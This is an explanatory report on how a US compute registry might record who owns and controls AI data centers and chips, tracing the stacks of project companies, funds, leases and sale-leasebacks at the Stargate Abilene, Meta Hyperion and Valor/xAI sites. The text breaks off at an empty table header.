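# Beneficial ownership and foreign control disclosure for AI data centers

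## What a compute registry is and why it would ask about owners

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds thousands of specialized chips and the power supply, cooling and networks they need. Companies use these sites to train AI models and to run them for customers. A compute registry would be a government list of the largest such clusters of chips, and their owners or operators would have to file declarations to keep it up to date. No such registry is known to be in force in the United States. The federal government began building something close to one in 2023 and 2024 but never finished it. Several 2026 bills deal with large data centers, mostly with their power and water. Neither the unfinished scheme nor the most detailed of those bills includes a question about who owns the machines.

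It can be hard to say who owns an AI data center because it can have several owners at once. In an invented example, a family trust owns the land under a campus in Ohio and leases it out for 99 years. A developer owns the building, with its transformers and cooling plant. The chips, which can cost more than everything around them, belong to a company that exists only to hold them. A cloud company is the operator. Its staff run and repair the machines and guard the site, though the company may own nothing there. An AI developer is the tenant and decides what the chips compute. A bank lent most of the money and can take the chips if the borrower defaults. The chip company's investors might be a pension fund and a sovereign fund (an investment company that a state owns or controls). At another site, a single large technology company might fill nearly all of these roles, and a registry form has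 to work for both sites.

The legal owner of an asset is the person or company that holds title to it. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if someone else holds legal title. Control is the power to decide important matters for a business, and it can come from shares, a board seat, a veto or a contract clause. Each law sets its own tests for ownership and control, often with a percentage threshold. In Ohio, the chip company is the legal owner of the chips. If the pension fund holds 80 percent of that company's shares, it owns most of the company, but the sovereign fund still has much of the control if it can veto any sale of the chips and any change of operator.

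### The federal attempt to count clusters

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023) on November 1, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. Anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the order covered machines in a single data center that were linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

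Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of that period, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so it took roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. At 700 watts each, those chips draw 70 megawatts, before counting servers and cooling. Newer chips do more operations per watt, so smaller and smaller buildings can reach the same threshold as the hardware improves.

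Under the order's three verbs, some of the parties in Ohio would have had to report and others would not. The chip company acquired a cluster, and the cloud company arguably possesses one. The landowner, the bank and the investors have done neither. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, paraphrases the duty as one on firms "owning or developing" clusters, but the order also covers possession, and a company can possess machines that belong to somebody else. On either reading, the reporting company had to describe its cluster but did not have to disclose its shareholders.

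Section 4.2 covered foreigners only as customers. The order directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Under such rules, the provider would have reported a foreign company that rented the Ohio cluster for such a run, but the order had no similar requirement for a foreign fund that owned half the cluster.

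Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, published the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. BIS kept the 10^20 figure, raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the wording about a single data center. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Each would have emailed BIS every quarter, listing what it had or planned to have within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a doubtful one.

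The list of topics for those questions did include ownership, but only of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), by Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, summarizes the rule as having companies report "development details, ownership, and cybersecurity", and a reader could take "ownership" there to mean ownership of the machines. The other topics were training activities, the results of safety tests and anything else that bore on safety or national security. The questions "may not be limited to" these topics, so BIS could have asked about shareholders, but the draft didn't require it to.

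The definition of who had to report also did not distinguish foreign-owned companies from American-owned ones. A "covered U.S. person" included any entity organized under US law and anyone located in the country. A Delaware company wholly owned by a foreign state would have qualified and sent in the same kind of quarterly email as Microsoft.

President Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, as the White House reported to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The rule was still a draft at the end of 2024. AGORA, a tracker of AI laws, listed it as not finalized in its entry on the *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from that November. No final version or notice of withdrawal has been found since. BIS also cited the Defense Production Act itself and a 2012 delegation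 of power as authority for the rule. A later administration could therefore probably write a similar rule without reviving Biden's order, provided that the Act is in force, though nobody has tested this inference.

### The bills of 2026

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia took a different approach in S.5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*. He introduced it on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Finance Committee, according to PolicySoup's page on *S. 5054 (119th)* (2026). The disclosure half of the bill covers any data center with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it does AI work, except those that serve only the federal government. The operator would file estimates 180 days before opening and a report every December. The reports would list monthly water and electricity use, peak demand, on-site generation, greenhouse gas emissions, backup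 generators and their fuel, the state's setback rules for data centers (how far a building must stand from its property line), and any zoning variances or special permits. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports every year. Operators would face penalties of up to $50,000 a day for negligently failing to file, and up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to file or lying.

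The bill requires no information about who owns the land, the building or the chips, or about tenants, lenders or investors. Only the operator, defined as "any person that operates a covered data center", has to report. This weakens the bill even on its own subject, because operators must disclose only the water rights they hold and the power contracts they are party to. If the developer in Ohio signed the contract with the utility, the cloud company could truthfully leave that line blank. The drafters plainly knew that the user and the owner may be different companies, because the tax half of the same bill has a special depreciation rule for leased AI data centers.

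In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), lawyers at King & Spalding advised the parties to work out who controls the utility, water and land-use data and to divide up the reporting work in their project agreements. They noted that the bill doesn't specify which federal agency would collect the penalties, and thought it unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends. A companion bill from Warner, S.5061, would create a public registry of frontier models, but not of the machines that train them.

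Other senators' bills define the companies they cover differently. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), covers private companies that own, operate or maintain a data center of 20 megawatts or more, or plan to within five years. That definition includes the developer in Ohio as well as the cloud company, but does not by itself include anyone who owns the developer. Senator Dick Durbin's S.4213, which came before the U.S. Congress in March 2026, would again make the operator responsible for reporting, with a yearly report on energy and water required at 25 megawatts of peak demand.

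### What researchers have proposed

Researchers who write about compute registers mostly want to track chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. They would start with declarations and inspections, or by monitoring chip factories, and then monitor the chips with cameras or with hardware that reports its own location. They prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings because few companies make advanced chips, a secret data center may be hard to find, and better distributed training will let many data centers work as one.

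*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) starts even further up the supply chain. Chip makers and suppliers would report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales records to an international body, and inspectors would check those reports against factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. Both proposals assume far more international cooperation than a US registry would need. They are useful here mainly because they raise the choice between registering buildings and registering chips. A list of buildings is easier to compile, because a large site is hard to hide from the utility that supplies its electricity. But if the chips were moved, the list would still show the cluster at its old site.

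*Governing Through the Cloud* argues more modestly that the 2023 scheme's threshold was too high to cover every cluster able to train a frontier model, but that the government would still have learned from the reports which companies it needed to talk to.

### What the government could do with the names

If a registry asked about ownership, the government could use the answers for four purposes. A registry that recorded only operators would fall short on each for a different reason.

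The most basic reason to ask who is behind a site is to find a responsible party. When something goes wrong, an official needs to contact someone who can act. The case for recording only the operator is strongest here, because the operator has the staff and the logs, and can let in an inspector or stop a job the same afternoon. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, also treat operators as a way for governments to exert legal authority over data centers abroad, since a state can claim authority over its own companies there. In their sample of 775 data center projects outside the United States, US companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the total by investment value. They could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, so even a registry that recorded only operators would add to the public record.

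But the operator cannot promise that the chips will stay where they are, or pay for a new security system that the building owner refuses to install. A fine of $100,000 a day comes to $36.5 million a year, which could bankrupt an operating company with few assets of its own. When the operator's contract ends, the registry lists a company that has left. It may also be unclear who the operator is. Richardson and colleagues counted a company as the operator if it ran the facility or provided the cloud service. In one building those can be two companies, and each could say that the other should file.

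Ownership data could also help to spot influence by a foreign adversary, meaning a country that a US law or rule names as hostile, such as China or Russia. An investor from such a country might use a board seat to learn who the tenants are and how the site is guarded, or a veto to steer the choice of operator. An owner of the building would have keys to it. None of this is visible if the registry lists only a well-known American cloud company. Listing only the operator could also cause false alarm, since a foreign operator may be working for American owners who could dismiss it at the end of its contract. The form has to cover control as well as shareholders' names and percentages, because a foreign fund with a large stake and no votes may have less influence than a small shareholder with a veto.

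Enforcing export controls also requires knowing who owns the chips. US rules restrict where the most advanced AI chips may go and who may buy them, and the hard part is tracking the chips after the first sale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that governments use registry data to investigate buyers who may be passing chips on, and to refuse licenses to exporters whose reports look suspicious. To do this, an investigator compares the seller's invoice, which names the buyer, with the registry entry. If the registry lists only the operator, the two names differ at every leased site, and the investigator cannot tell an ordinary lease from a diversion. The operator may also not know where the chips will go when the lease ends, because the owner decides that.

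The last use is to add up how much compute one owner holds across its sites. Suppose an investor owns three companies, each with a cluster of 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and hires a different operator for each. The total is 1.2 × 10^20, a fifth above the threshold in the 2024 draft. No cluster would have reached the threshold alone unless fast networking joined the three sites, and a list of operators would show three small, unrelated businesses. Such a list could just as easily overstate concentration, because an operator that runs five sites for five unrelated owners would appear to be one large holder. Scher and Thiergart explain that small clusters could matter because distributed training may let several groups of around 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together. A registry meant to catch such totals therefore has to include sites that are too small to matter on their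 own.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the location and ownership of chips can reveal only so much about their use, because most AI development happens on rented chips. The paper proposes adding rules that make cloud companies identify their customers and report very large jobs. If the AI developer in Ohio has rented the whole cluster for five years, the investors collect rent while the developer has use of the machines. Totaling chips by owner shows who could sell them or refuse to renew the lease, but the government would have to ask about the tenant to find out who could train a large model on them this year.

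## Project companies, joint ventures and funds behind an AI campus

Money usually reaches an AI campus through a stack of companies and funds, each owning a share of the one below. Public records tend to name only the company at the bottom, while most of the money comes from investors several layers up. Suppose the developer in the Ohio example needed $400 million of equity (money from owners rather than lenders) for its building.

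The lowest company in the ownership chain is a project company, which exists to hold one site or building. It holds title to the building, signs the lease and the construction loan, and often has no employees. Its owner has all the votes and receives whatever cash is left after the loan payments. Outsiders can find the project company's name in deeds, permits and tax agreements. Haskell County, Texas, for example, made a tax agreement with Haskell DC Owner, LLC, a Delaware company that owns land there and will own the buildings on it. A new Delaware company does not have to name its owners in its formation documents, so an outsider's search may stop there.

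A holding company owns the shares of the project company, and often of sister companies that each have one building, but it does not itself own the land or machines. If the borrower defaults, a lender with a claim on those shares can take over the whole site in one step. A buyer can also acquire the site through the shares, without a transfer of the deed. The public seldom learns of a holding company unless its name appears on a permit. Its votes and profits pass to its own shareholders.

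In Ohio those shareholders are the partners in a joint venture. The developer put up $40 million and an investment fund $360 million. Their contract sets out which decisions each partner votes on. Typically the developer runs the project from day to day, but both partners must agree before anyone sells the building, refinances it or replaces the operator. They often share profits in proportion to what they invested until the fund has earned an agreed return, after which the developer takes a larger cut. The partners may announce the venture in a press release, but they rarely publish the contract.

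The fund is a partnership run by its general partner, which invested only $6 million of the $360 million. Its limited partners supplied the rest. The fund owns the stake in the joint venture, but the general partner decides how to vote it. The general partner also collects a yearly fee and commonly a fifth of the profits, and the limited partners get the remaining profits. Fund managers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission file a public document, Form ADV, that gives the approximate share of each private fund owned by people outside the United States, but not their names.

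One of the limited partners is a feeder fund, which pools money from investors with similar tax needs and passes it on to the main fund. This one passed on $150 million, of which $100 million came from a sovereign fund. The sovereign fund has supplied a quarter of the equity in the building and can expect roughly a quarter of the profits before fees, but it has no vote at the site. The general partner supplied 1.5 percent and votes a 90 percent stake. Neither the feeder nor the main fund has to publish a list of its investors. Many American public pension funds disclose which funds they have joined, so an outsider can sometimes trace ownership down from the investor, but sovereign funds vary widely in how much they disclose.

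### How a minority investor gains influence

Limited partners can lose only the money they invested. They stay out of management partly because, under some states' laws, running the business puts that protection at risk. Delaware, where many funds are formed, still lets them advise the general partner and sit on committees.

Large investors often get a seat on the fund's advisory committee. The committee mostly rules on conflicts of interest, such as when the general partner wants to sell a building from one of its funds to another. It does not choose data centers or tenants, but its members may learn more about the assets than other investors do. An investor can also negotiate a side letter, a contract with the general partner that the public never sees. Most side letters deal with routine matters such as lower fees, extra reports or an exemption from investments that the investor's own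 rules forbid, but they can also promise a committee seat or an early offer of co-investments.

A co-investment right lets an investor put extra money into a particular deal alongside the fund. Suppose the sovereign fund takes over $20 million of the main fund's stake in the Ohio joint venture and holds it directly. That is only 5 percent of the equity, but the sovereign fund now negotiates directly with the developer and can ask for a board seat and a veto over the choice of operator, neither of which it got with its $100 million investment in the feeder fund. A veto holder can also trade its consent for influence over other decisions. For example, if the developer needs consent to refinance by March, the holder can ask for a say in choosing the next tenant in return.

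The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026) that sovereign funds increasingly enter data centers through joint ventures, purchases of whole platforms and minority stakes with governance rights. It adds that funds investing as limited partners may keep their rights passive enough to limit the jurisdiction of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States. The same fund's influence could therefore vary from one campus to another.

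### Why companies build the layers

Developers set up separate project companies mostly for ordinary commercial reasons. If a fire or a lawsuit ruins one company, its creditors normally cannot reach the building next door or the investors' other money. Lenders also like the separation because it shields their loan from the developer's troubles elsewhere. The Texas Comptroller's *Data Centers in Texas*, a public list of sites registered for a sales tax exemption, includes a company named for its purpose, Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC. Another entry, for a campus that the AI developer Anthropic occupies, lists 14 companies as owners, several with "Power" in their names and several with a building number.

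Tax is another reason. A partnership generally pays no income tax, so the investors pay tax once, on their shares of the profit. Foreign and tax-exempt investors often invest through a feeder fund containing a corporation that pays the US tax and files the returns in their place.

The layers also let each party take the risks it understands. Blue Owl, an American asset manager, tells investors that the lease structure of its real estate arm leaves it with no risk from construction, power delivery or operating costs. The developer or the tenant usually carries those risks instead.

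The layers hide changes in ownership from outsiders, as well as the owners' names. If the Ohio fund sells its stake in the joint venture, the deed, the lease and the building permit still show the same project company. The layers also make it harder to add up one investor's holdings, since each site has its own project company.

### The Stargate campus at Abilene

The campus at Abilene, Texas, is the flagship of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. It has eight original buildings, and two more are under construction beside them. In the table, "documented" means a company involved or a public body has stated the link, "reported" means only journalists or outside analysts have, and "unknown" means none of these sources has.

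| Link | Original eight buildings | Two-building expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium (documented) | Lancium (reported) |
| Title to the buildings | Abilene DC 1, LLC and Abilene DC 3 to DC 8 (documented) | Abilene DC 9 and DC 10 (documented) |
| Investors behind the buildings | Crusoe, Blue Owl funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure (documented); their percentages (unknown) | Unknown |
| Tenant | Oracle (documented) | Microsoft as customer (documented); form of contract (unknown) |
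| Owner of the chips | Oracle (reported) | Microsoft (reported) |
| User | OpenAI (documented) | Microsoft (reported as likely) |
| Investors in the Blue Owl funds | Unknown | Unknown whether any fund takes part |

Lancium, an energy infrastructure company, has the clearest role in the chain of companies behind the campus. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), a local development body, called it the "owner and master developer" of the campus in March 2025 and confirmed that it leases part of the land to Crusoe, a data center developer. TEDC (2024), the state's economic development association, had earlier put the leased area at about 90 acres. Lancium and the owners of the buildings borrow separately. TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* reports Lancium raising $600 million for the first 1.2 gigawatts.

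A joint venture owns the buildings. Crusoe (2024) announced it on October 15, 2024, as a $3.4 billion venture for two buildings with funds managed by Blue Owl and with Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data center investment firm. JPMorgan Chase arranged the construction loan, which Kirkland & Ellis, Blue Owl's law firm, put at $2.3 billion in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). That leaves about $1.1 billion for equity if the venture had no other debt. On May 21, 2025, Crusoe (2025) and the same partners announced a second phase that added six buildings and brought the venture to $15 billion. Sacra, a private-company research firm, splits the financing into $9.6 billion of debt from JPMorgan and $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and Blue Owl.

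Neither announcement gives the partners' ownership percentages, board seats or vetoes. The 2024 deal was a "forward takeout", which usually means an investor commits in advance to buy out or refinance the developer when the building is ready. Crusoe may therefore own less of the first two buildings today than it did during construction, but no public statement confirms this or rules it out.

State records show the companies beneath the venture. The Comptroller's list has Abilene DC 1, LLC as an owner in the first two entries (alongside Lancium LLC in the first), then one company per entry from Abilene DC 3 to Abilene DC 8. A March 2025 building record on the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a different owner, Data Center 3-8 Hold Co, LLC, for "Crusoe Building 4". Both records may be right, since the name suggests a holding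 company above six project companies, one for each building in the second phase.

Older records are less consistent about the owner. In July 2024, three months before the first joint venture, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation listed Lancium Abilene LLC as the owner of Building 1. By that December, the department's record for fitting out Building 2 listed Abilene DC 1, LLC, at a Denver address. All three records give the same telephone number for the owner, which an outsider could use to connect the companies. None of them mentions Blue Owl or Primary Digital Infrastructure.

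It is harder to say who operates the campus. Crusoe announced in 2024 that it would design, build and operate the first two buildings. The Comptroller's list, however, gives Oracle America, Inc. and Lancium companies as the operators of the eight original entries. The Texas Comptroller's *Qualifying Data Centers Frequently Asked Questions* define an operator as a person who controls access to the data center, and several companies on one campus could fit that description. Crusoe may also be missing because it claims no exemption. The Texas statute, in FindLaw's copy, requires an applicant to name the occupant but only those owners and operators who will claim the exemption. Some entries elsewhere in Texas list no owner.

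The partners did not name their tenant in either announcement, and in 2024 they described it only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant". The Development Corporation of Abilene's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an entry for a state award, identified the tenant as Oracle, and the Comptroller lists an Oracle subsidiary as the occupant. According to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, the original plan was for Oracle to sublease the site to Microsoft for use by OpenAI.

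Oracle owns the chips in the buildings and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by the research group Epoch AI. As of July 2026, Epoch AI put the site's cost at $31.2 billion and its computing power at about a million H100 equivalents. That cost is roughly twice the size of the joint venture, so much of the campus's funding probably came from outside the venture and would be missed by a registry that traced only the ownership of the buildings.

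### What changed in 2026

Oracle, OpenAI and Crusoe had been discussing a larger campus since mid-2025. The talks collapsed over financing terms and OpenAI's changing forecasts, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. Nvidia then reportedly gave Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it try to attract Meta as a tenant, so that the new buildings would hold Nvidia's chips instead of AMD's. If the report is right, a supplier tried to influence the choice of tenant without an ownership stake, and no ownership declaration would have revealed it.

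Microsoft took the space instead. On March 27, Crusoe (2026) announced two buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant for Microsoft, with the first building to receive power in mid-2027. EnergyCapitalHTX, a Houston energy news site, reports that Lancium owns the adjacent land as well. Accounts differ on what Microsoft acquired. *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WTOP News, describes Microsoft as "taking over" a construction project. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* describes it as acquiring the site and owning the chips there.

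The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists Abilene DC9, LLC as the owner of the ninth building and Abilene DC10, LLC as the owner of the tenth. Each building has an estimated cost of $6.3 billion. The Comptroller's list, where both entries date from June 2026, shows the same companies as owners and occupants and does not include Microsoft. Microsoft may have bought the companies, rented the buildings or ordered a service from Crusoe, and each arrangement would call for a different answer on a registry form. Microsoft also holds roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, according to the Associated Press story, so it has an indirect interest in the user of the eight buildings next door.

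Crusoe's ownership may be changing too. Deutscher (2026), in *AI data center builder Crusoe reportedly raising $3B at $30B valuation*, reported a funding round in July that would give new investors 9 or 10 percent of the company, depending on whether the valuation includes the new money. The round would change who indirectly owns Crusoe's stake at Abilene, but the project companies' names would stay the same.

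The Stargate name can also confuse readers about who owns the Abilene buildings. The program's backers include SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, but backing the program does not imply owning the buildings, and neither company appears in the announcements of the joint venture or in these state records. Blue Owl is listed on a stock exchange, so its filings can show who owns shares in the manager, but the money for the buildings came from funds that it manages. The company describes its clients only as institutions, individuals and insurers, which could include an Ohio pension fund or a foreign state.

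## Leases and sale-leasebacks that separate ownership from control

Tracing every shareholder above an AI campus may not reveal who controls it, because an owner can sign away most of its powers in a lease. The tenant pays rent and gets possession for a set time. The owner keeps title, the right to take the property back when the lease ends, and any other rights the contract reserves. Those other rights vary with the type of lease, but the industry uses the names of lease types loosely, and only the contract determines what each party may do.

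The family trust that owns the land in Ohio keeps very little control over the building. Under its ground lease, the developer put up the building and normally owns it until the 99-year lease ends, when it goes to the trust along with the land. Until then the trust collects rent, and its approval may be required for a sale of the lease or a change of use, but it has no key to the building. Its strongest power is to end the lease if the developer stops paying, in which case the developer would lose the whole building. Lenders to the developer therefore usually insist that the landowner notify them of any breach and give them time to fix it.

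How much control the developer keeps depends on the type of lease. Under a powered-shell lease, the developer supplies the structure and an electricity connection, and the tenant installs the computers' electrical and cooling equipment. The tenant also hires the staff and controls who enters. The developer can inspect the building after giving notice and has a say over structural changes and subletting. If it also holds the utility contract, it could in principle have the power cut, but doing so would breach the lease.

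Under a fully serviced lease, the developer also runs the cooling, backup power and security, and promises to keep them working. The tenant brings its computers and decides what runs on them. It may lock its own rooms, but the developer's staff see who comes and goes, and they can reach every switch between the utility and the racks because they maintain the equipment. The developer may therefore be able to stop the computers within minutes, even if it has few legal rights over them.

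A chip lease covers machines instead of space. When the lease ends, the owner takes the chips back or sells them. Until then, the tenant houses and repairs them, installs the software and holds the administrator passwords. Many chip leases are "triple net", meaning the tenant pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes on top of the rent, so the owner may never send anyone to the site. The owner usually forbids the tenant to move or sublet the chips without consent. Such a clause could help a registry that tracks chips, because it gives the owner a contractual reason to know where they are.

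### A sale-leaseback step by step

In a sale-leaseback, a company sells an asset and rents it back. Suppose the AI developer in Ohio bought the chips itself for $500 million, then sold them to the chip company at that price and rented them back for five years.

First, the two companies sign a bill of sale, and the chip company pays and becomes the legal owner, while the chips stay where they are. The United States has no title register for chips comparable to the county records that hold deeds to land. Owners and lenders often file a short public notice with a state, called a UCC financing statement, to warn other creditors of their claim. It identifies the parties and describes the equipment, sometimes only in general terms.

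The AI developer then pays $120 million a year in rent, or $600 million over five years. The chip company recovers the $500 million price and earns $100 million before its own costs. It also gets the chips' remaining value when the lease ends.

The lease may give the AI developer an option to renew, say for two more years. The chip company cannot promise the chips to anyone else for those years until the AI developer declines. The developer can therefore keep control for much longer than the initial term without committing to the extra years in advance.

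A repurchase right matters more. If the AI developer may buy the chips back at their market value, the chip company keeps the gain or loss on them. If the developer may buy them back for $50 million when they are likely to be worth $150 million, it will almost certainly do so, and the deal starts to look like a loan. Under US accounting rules, a repurchase option usually stops a deal from counting as a sale, unless the price is the market value when the option is exercised and similar assets are readily available. So does a leaseback that uses up most of the asset's value. The seller then keeps the asset on its balance sheet and records the cash as borrowing. Accountants call this a "failed" sale-leaseback, even though the buyer may hold valid legal title.

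If the AI developer stops paying, the chip company can end the lease after a notice period, demand the chips and sue for the missing rent. But the chips are in a building that belongs to the developer, and the cloud company's staff guard them. The chip company needs agreements with both companies, preferably signed at the start, before it can remove the chips. If the AI developer files for bankruptcy, the law halts repossession while the developer decides whether to keep the lease and pay what it owes. A judge could also rule that the lease was really a loan, which would make the chip company a lender with a claim on the chips rather than their owner. A registry entry for "legal owner" could therefore turn out to be wrong years later, even if everyone filed in good faith.

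### Meta's Hyperion campus

On October 21, 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture to develop and own the Hyperion data center campus, which Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent. They agreed to pay their proportional shares of about $27 billion for the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. That description does not include servers, so Meta will presumably own or rent the chips separately. Registries of buildings and chips would then list different owners at Hyperion, and the joint venture would appear only in the first.

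Meta contributed the land and the unfinished construction, the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Meta also signed leases on the property it had contributed, which makes the deal resemble a sale-leaseback. It differs from an ordinary one because Meta kept a fifth of the venture and much of the campus had not been built yet.

Most of the money is borrowed. A holding company called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of bonds, mainly to the bond manager Pimco, according to TecnoAndroid's *Hyperion*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Perera (2026), in *The Clocks on One Building*, reports that the bonds mature in May 2049 and that S&P rated them A+, one notch below Meta. The Blue Owl funds' share of the development cost is about $21.6 billion, so the rest of the bond money presumably pays interest until the rent starts,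 among other costs.

The rent starts in 2029. Each lease initially runs for four years, and Meta can extend it to as many as 20 years. The largest technology companies rarely sign data center leases for less than ten years, according to Bisnow, a property news site. In its report for the quarter ended March 31, 2026, Meta (2026) put its initial lease commitment at about $12.31 billion, less than half of what the bondholders lent.

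Meta filled much of that gap with a residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves a building and certain other conditions apply, it must pay the venture any shortfall between the building's market value and a preset amount. These amounts total about $28 billion at first and decline over time. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits the guarantee with setting off a bidding war among lenders.

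Meta considers a payment under the guarantee improbable and has recorded no liability for it. It reports a maximum possible loss from the venture of $45.99 billion as of the end of March 2026, which includes its stake, the money it still has to put in, the rent and the full guarantee. That is about 1.7 times the development cost of the campus, of which Meta owns 20 percent.

Meta also manages the construction and the property and will occupy the whole campus, but it does not include the venture's assets and debts in its own accounts. Accounting rules require a company with a financial interest in such a venture to consolidate it if the company has the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's economic results and has significant exposure to those results. Meta concluded that those activities were finding new tenants and selling individual properties, and that it does not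 have the power to direct them.

The Wall Street Journal's reporting, as relayed by TecnoAndroid, casts doubt on that conclusion, because Meta has a central role in the project and bears the risk of delays and construction cost overruns. The objection is strong while Meta remains the tenant, since no one needs to find a new one. But if Meta leaves, someone else will choose the next tenant, and that choice matters to a government that wants to know who could gain access to a large AI site. Because Meta could run the entire site without having the right to choose its successor, a registry would have to cover both who operates the site and who chooses the next tenant.

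If Meta decides in the early 2030s not to renew its lease, all or part of the campus could also be put up for sale and change owners. According to Perera's account of the S&P analysis, the contracts then provide for a prompt sale process, and the guarantee would repay the remaining debt in most plausible cases.

Deutscher (2026), in *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*, reported in July that Meta had raised its investment in the campus to more than $50 billion since the deal. The increase may include servers, buildings outside the joint venture or both, so the 80/20 split may not apply to everything on the campus.

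That same month Meta used the structure again for a campus in El Paso, Texas, with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. Meta again holds 20 percent, and it can extend its four-year leases four times, for up to 20 years in all. The financing includes $12.5 billion of debt. IBTimes UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt* describes Meta as the developer, operator and sole tenant, and the bonds as secured by 20 years of its rent, although the leases initially commit Meta to only four years. The borrower is a holding company called Sopaipilla Investor. As with Beignet, an outsider could not tell from the name who is behind the company.

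### The chips leased to xAI

The investment firm Valor Equity Partners manages a fund called Valor Compute Infrastructure, which buys AI chips and rents them to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On January 7, 2026, the investment manager Apollo (2026) announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for the fund's $5.4 billion purchase of computing equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips. Nvidia is an anchor limited partner in the fund, according to tEDmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*. Nvidia therefore keeps an indirect financial interest in the chips after selling them.

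Apollo financed a second purchase in February, for the same amounts as the first. Apollo's summary of the deal, *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, describes a new project company that buys chips directly from the manufacturer and leases them out for five years on a triple-net basis. Lenders led by Apollo supplied $3.5 billion at a fixed 7.375 percent, with first claim on the collateral, and investors led by Valor supplied $1.9 billion of equity. The debt is due on February 18, 2031. An outsider could easily mistake the two purchases for one. Longport's *PE giant Apollo provides $3 billion in financing to purchase NVIDIA chips*, citing The Information, describes the February loan as Apollo's second to such a vehicle, following a $3.5 billion loan in November 2025. The November loan is probably the one Apollo announced in January.

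SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, and disclosed more about the leases as it prepared to go public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 3, lists three equipment leases between Valor and an xAI subsidiary, with total payments of about $7.0 billion, $6.6 billion and $6.6 billion. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Each total is well above the $5.4 billion price Apollo stated for each of its two deals. If the third purchase was similar in size, the rent should repay the cost of the equipment in all three cases without any resale of the chips.

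The two sides of these leases are linked through Antonio Gracias, Valor's founder and chief executive, who sits on SpaceX's board. Before the share sale, SpaceX attributed 7.3 percent of its Class A shares to him through Valor entities, though he disclaims ownership beyond his financial interest in them. A registry form that recorded only the chips' legal owner would not show this connection or the change in the tenant's ultimate parent from xAI's own holding company to SpaceX.

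SpaceX also writes in the registration statement that "we own and operate" what it believes are the largest AI training clusters on Earth. It may own many of the chips outright, but accounting could also explain part of the claim. A forum thread, *SpaceX S-1*, quotes a passage from the registration statement about roughly $9 billion of obligations for AI equipment "recorded as failed sale-leaseback transactions". JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall* gives the same amount for the Valor leases and reports that the xAI subsidiary kept operational control while Valor acted much like a secured lender. Both accounts are secondhand, but they agree and fit the terms of the leases. If they are right, Valor's companies hold title to chips that appear on SpaceX's balance sheet.

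The companies that use the machines can also change. Anthropic, a rival of xAI, pays SpaceX $15 billion a year to use its computing infrastructure until May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. It is unclear whether any of that work runs on Valor's chips. If it does, one company owns the chips, another operates them and a third uses them.

### Five meanings of "who owns this?"

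A lawyer, an accountant and a site manager would give different answers to a form that asks only who owns a cluster, and each could be answering honestly. Entries marked "inferred" in the table are based on each company's role because the full contracts are not public.

| If the question is about | Hyperion buildings | Chips bought in February 2026 for xAI |
|---|---|---|
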